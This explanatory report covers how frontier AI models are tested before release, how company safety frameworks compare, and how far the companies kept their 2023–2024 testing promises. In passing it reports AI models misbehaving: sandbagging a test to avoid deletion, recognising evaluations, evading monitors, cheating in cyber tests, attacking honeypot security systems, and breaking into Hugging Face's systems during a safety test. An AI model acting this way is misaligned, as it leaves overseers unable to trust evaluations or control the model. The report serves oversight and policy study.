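# Industry-Proposed Testing Frameworks for Frontier AI and How They Compare with Government Testing

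## What testing before release involves and who can require it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026, examples included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can write software and work through long technical tasks without step-by-step human guidance. There is no agreed cutoff for what counts as a frontier model. Some rules define frontier models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, and others by what the model can do.

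Pre-deployment testing measures a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and its safeguards before release. Companies still do much of this work internally, according to *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Business Standard, November 2026). Nonprofits and government institutes also do some of it. Since 2023, companies and governments have produced rules for this testing, ranging from public promises to statutes with penalties.

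The case for testing before release is that a developer can't be sure what a new model can do until someone tries it. Axios warned in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if testing falls behind, models that can hack companies or help with bioweapons could reach the public before anyone knows they have those abilities. Companies also use the results to improve their safeguards and reassure customers. Governments want their own view of the risks. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 to provide one, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years.

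Testers concentrate on a few dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build these models, described the usual ones in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own. Some developers also test for deception and attempts to undermine human control. Those tests address loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop.

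For cyberattack tests, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which it describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. An AI agent works through the attack by itself, and the testers count the steps it completes. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* cites AISI's estimate that human experts would need about 20 hours. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

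### From access to the release decision

Testers first need access to the model, and how much they get varies a lot. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let the tester train the model further on chosen data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Deeper access lets testers find more, but it also means a leak could do the developer more harm.

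Testers may receive a model with or without its safeguards, and this changes what a score means. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore keep versions with fewer safety restrictions, which the Frontier Model Forum calls low-refusal models, for testing only. They test these because a motivated attacker may get past the refusals anyway, with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them) or some extra training.

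Access also depends on how much time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues report that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with Astra but got four, and it cut the scope of its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluators also told Axios that they share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits.

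Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They vary the prompts, supply tools, build software that lets the model run commands and try again, and allow it more computation per answer. Elicitation has no natural stopping point. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort that a realistic adversary would make, and leaving a margin because people keep finding better techniques in the months after a release.

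To score a model, testers compare its result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The easiest method is to check whether the new model does better on standard benchmarks than an older model that the developer already considers safe. If it does, testers can look at a specific bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would lack. The most direct method simulates much of the threat. Novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. These studies provide strong evidence, but O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that they are slow and hard to fit into the time before a release.

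OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of testing rules the company wrote for itself, has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model crosses it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra crosses this threshold.

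OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, that had been disclosed more recently. Astra did well on those too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

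People at OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence met the threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and does not set a benchmark score. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that one of the hardest parts of such an assessment is deciding what level of performance removes a real barrier to harm.

Developers also test a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, which is why OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems, using "honeypot" tasks so hard that such an attack was a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests in one simulated setting, while Astra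 never did.

The release decision comes last, and it is rarely a plain yes or no. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model on 3 September with the most advanced cyber functions open only to a small group of testers. Outsiders helped with the testing, but OpenAI set the threshold and judged both that the model crossed it and that the safeguards were good enough.

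### Who runs the test and whether anyone can insist on it

The company, an external evaluator such as SecureBio, or a government body can carry out an AI test. Knowing which one does so tells you little about whether the test is compulsory, and vice versa, though public debate tends to conflate the two questions.

Government testing can be voluntary. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known as CAISSI since autumn 2026), examine models by agreement with the developers. Being part of a government gave UK AISI no obvious advantage when Anthropic was preparing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with the model.

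A law can require testing but let the company do it itself. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, has hired its own outside specialists, as The Irish Times reported in *'You should freak out'* (2026). One of them is METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and also works with the companies that build them.

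NPR found no law that requires developers to give outside evaluators access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He blames this for the short testing windows and limited access. O'Brien wants the US Congress to consider requiring secure access for outside evaluators.

Independent testing and legal requirements solve different problems. A company can refuse an outside tester unless the law requires it to accept one. If the law requires testing but not by outsiders, the company can test its own models, and the threat of a penalty helps only if a regulator can tell when that testing is poor.

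### Six questions for any testing regime

Beyond those two matters, regimes differ in details that decide how much a test is worth. Six questions bring most of them out.

1. Which models does the regime cover? Updates count as well as new products. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, half the later version's rate, and AISI warned that a notable jump in capability doesn't always need a new release.
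2. Who runs the tests? A useful answer includes how deep their access goes and who pays them.
3. When do they test? The days before launch may be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the middle of a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) accordingly dealt with AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.
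4. Against what standard? The company may write its own threshold, or someone else may write it. A standard can also govern the test and not the model: SecureBio follows AEF-1, which sets minimum working conditions for evaluators.
5. What follows a failure or a refusal? Crossing a threshold may lead to stronger safeguards, a delay, a fine or nothing. If a company declines a voluntary test, the tester simply never sees the model.
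6. Who sees the results? In October 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review of part of its risk report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), and asked for no redactions. The next month was different. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had happened.

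### What the results leave open

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have used a poor prompt or had too little time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers usually examine one model at a time, while an attacker could combine two with complementary strengths.

Evaluators acknowledged the limits of testing in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex, and called the situation "a mess." Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*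 that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. In November, Anthropic wrote of its own tests that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

The most awkward problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. O'Brien cites UK AISI's testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Such a model might behave well only because it has recognised the test, or it might hide an ability, which testers call sandbagging. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct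 answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

Apollo Research warned in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception and similar behaviour, and it wants access to model internals for that reason. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, covers attempts to address the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use and by keeping information about evaluations out of training data. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but less than it used to. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, OpenAI admitted that the model could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade its monitors in these adversarial trials, so the results show that the model can do this but not that it tends to.

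Cheating also makes test scores unreliable. The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that UK AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for rule-breaking in cyber tests, and all five tried it. Some took shortcuts, and some did things the rules explicitly forbade.

The science of testing is least developed for loss of control. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether the models simply learned in training to game them. Mallen, who is more hopeful on one point, told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game a task, they are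 not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

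## The testing rules companies write for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the dangers they test for, the capability thresholds they watch and what they plan to do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such documents. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the companies still write their own, and all three have revised theirs since first publishing them.

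### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

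Another threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage making a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned with AI systems working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with their successors' training or evidence about their own safety. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

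Anthropic has had the most trouble with the remaining threshold, automated R&D. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in pace and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In the second case, the pace must be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not achieve that, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

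Anthropic publishes its main assessment, the Risk Report, every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater misalignment or R&D risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic also analyses a new release separately if it is significantly more capable than every model already analysed. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model raises the risk significantly, it gives itself 30 days to publish, so it can use such a model internally for weeks before outsiders hear of it.

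Anthropic sets no fixed list of tests to pass. It writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about them and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This approach can adapt as the science changes, but readers have to judge an argument rather than look up a score. Anthropic also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

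The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are much stricter for dangerous models. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep its existing protections, such as filters on harmful requests, vetting of users who get exemptions, and security controls. At the automated R&D threshold, it recommends that developers show that even users backed by the most capable states would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan at that threshold is to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes.

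The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose the risk anyway. Outside review of the report is required if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism, but can't stop a release.

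### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks what models can do in three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, for models that could make severe harm more likely through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create new routes to it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

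In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human help. For self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or the ability to keep producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic is also trying to identify the point at which AI research speeds itself up, but it looks for a doubling of the pace rather than a fivefold increase.

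OpenAI evaluates every frontier model it plans to release. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, and under the framework OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them.

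In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

### Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version, from September 2025, has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It reaches one of the research levels if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Google also describes, more tentatively,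 how it would deal with a model that might undermine human control.

Google runs "early warning" evaluations designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level, because capabilities may grow between rounds of testing. When a model reaches that level, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, before releasing the model. For the AI research levels, it does the same before large-scale internal use. Google's own governance bodies make the decision, and outside evaluators take part if Google wants their expertise.

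None of the three companies' frameworks specifies exactly how to measure a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried to provide a shared method. Its 2025 report on capability assessments describes the steps, including the use of low-refusal models, realistic elicitation and simulations of the threat. This makes it easier to compare companies' results. But each company still sets its own thresholds, and the Forum cannot punish a member that tests badly or releases a dangerous model.

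### What happened when models became dangerous

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An early version had also completed UK AISI's simulated corporate attack in some of its attempts. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

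Anthropic's delay of a frontier model is the best-known case of a company withholding one, but the company's framework didn't require it. Anthropic held the model back because of its skill at cyberattacks, for which the policy has no threshold. The decision shows that Anthropic was willing to withhold a model, but is little evidence of whether the policy can make it do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later included the delay in a list of the company's choices when replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised its record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot by making those choices, but said that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

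OpenAI does have a cyber threshold, and Astra put it to use. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also set up monitors to read the model's reasoning during training and testing and to interrupt risky activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the cost of the monitoring at about 20% in extra compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.)

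These were real burdens, but they fell short of a halt to all work on Astra. It's debatable whether the framework required a halt, because in August OpenAI had not placed Astra at the Critical level, only failed to rule that level out. It released Astra in September, two days after formally placing it at that level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the first users were organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on the strongest cyber functions would also block some legitimate defensive work.

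OpenAI also held back a model later that month, halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's automated R&D threshold produced a harder case. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.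 The estimates are too uncertain to meaningfully distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the policy attaches consequences to the difference.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which the policy allows. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. He also points out that Anthropic kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models, so readers can't check the basis for the decision.

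It isn't obvious what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires outside review when a model crosses the threshold, but the filing was about the company's pace. Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop, either. Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

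### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's earlier promise was simpler. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still allowed deployment only if a model was well short of the thresholds or already had the safeguards they required. In a footnote, though, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

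Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in the two situations above. In the situation where it is ahead, the promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would become an industry standard or shape legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's conclusion that parts of this plan worked and others did not.

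thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. But he thinks that it broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. In his follow-up on the details, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favourable. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the Risk Reports even though they rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

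I think both readings can be right about different things. The old promise had force only if Anthropic would actually have stopped, and the rewrite suggests that it would not have. But outsiders did lose a plainly worded promise they could hold the company to.

Smaller edits also changed deadlines and thresholds. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that its models had reached the threshold for automating entry-level research was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like." Version 3.0, two weeks later, dropped that threshold. In July Anthropic also narrowed the automated R&D threshold. It no longer counts as met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise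 be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace isn't a sign of this, but it was still changing the threshold as its models approached it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. The April 2025 version replaced these scores with a judgement of whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the new structure more sensible but says the text "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

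The same revision added that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had similarly warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

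OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that argument unconvincing. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its level for harmful manipulation five months later.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely drawn up in 2023. On 30 November Anthropic went beyond its written policy. Amodei postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced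 models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He also argued that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

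## The promises of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, but promises made jointly to governments are harder to change quietly because other people have copies of the text. AI companies have made two such sets of promises about testing, one to the White House in July 2023 and one to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Researchers and campaigners have since checked how far the companies kept them.

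### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on the eight commitments in the three-page text.

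The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out what harm they could do. They would do this both internally and with "independent domain experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope". They promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools (including control of physical systems), a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, as far as was responsible, and to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and governments.

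The companies promised to start immediately and continue until regulations covering the same issues came into force, with no deadline. The promises also set no minimum amount of testing, so a company could say it had done what it promised whether it red-teamed a model for an afternoon or for three months.

Much also depended on which models were "within scope". The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they allowed a company to release a model that only equalled its best rival's without testing it. The September version instead compared a new model with the most advanced one the same company had produced. This extended the commitments to companies behind the frontier but still excluded smaller or cheaper models.

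### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text is more demanding. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, lists sixteen original signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Cohere and Inflection. The other seven were xAI (United States), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), Mistral (France) and Zhipu (China), so the group was much more international than the White House group.

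These companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life. They would always do so before release, and "as appropriate" before and during training. The assessments should also consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators and the companies' home governments. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

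Unlike the White House commitments, these had a deadline. Every signatory had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

The text also gives the companies some ways to avoid or weaken their commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. "Frontier AI" covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess. The companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may also evolve, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Because the promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, on a literal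 reading a company may revise even that promise on the same condition.

### How the White House promises scored

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each built around words quoted from the text. The red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether the company red-teams internally, uses outsiders, and covers all the listed risks. A company got one point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator and zero if not. Scoring sixteen companies on all 30 indicators took 480 decisions.

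The researchers collected the companies' blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies dated up to 31 December 2024, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to judge it. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on a quarter of yes-or-no questions is a lot, and the researchers blame much of it on the wording of the commitments, which don't define, for example, what it takes to "protect children".

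The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 |
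| Public reporting | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The two averages for weight security differ because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their table of results. The average is 17% if Palantir is counted as zero and 23% if it is counted as 100%, and the commitment ranks last in both cases.

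The top score in the table is inflated because half of the companies did not make audio or image models but still got the points for marking such content. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The results for testing are much weaker. Seven companies showed that they red-teamed internally, and eight showed that they used outside red-teamers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented testing across all the risk areas they had promised to cover. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing non-public information with government, because they had agreed to give access to their models to the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has since been renamed. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety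 evaluations.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The Forum's six members at the time were among the largest developers of frontier models, and the promises fitted their business, so their higher average doesn't show that membership makes a company keep its word. Several of the others, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sell software and services, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it made sense to hold all sixteen to the same list.

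### What silence does to the scores

A zero in this study doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven and still score zero on them if it didn't disclose what it had done. It might have good reasons for not doing so, since a detailed account of how it guards its weights would help someone steal them, and it may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government.

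Companies also missed points when their descriptions were vague. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, as evidence that it had kept its promise, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

Other errors made the scores too high. The researchers took company documents at face value and gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

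There is no simple way to correct for this. Items score zero when there is no public evidence for them, so leaving those items out would give every company 100%. The 53% average therefore means that, on average, companies publicly documented about half of what they had promised. The share they actually did could be considerably higher, or lower if some of the documents are wrong.

How much benefit of the doubt a company deserves depends on the promise. Silence about weight security tells you very little about whether a company kept its word. But it's hard to see how confirming that outside experts had red-teamed its flagship model would help an attacker. A company that promised to publish safety evaluations and didn't has broken that promise, unless the model was out of scope or the results were too dangerous to release. Eleven companies did not get the point for publishing safety evaluations.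 Those exceptions may cover some of them, but probably not all.

A separate check gives some support to the overall findings. On the first anniversary of the commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and outside reporting of flaws. Both exercises are weakened by their reliance on the companies' own accounts.

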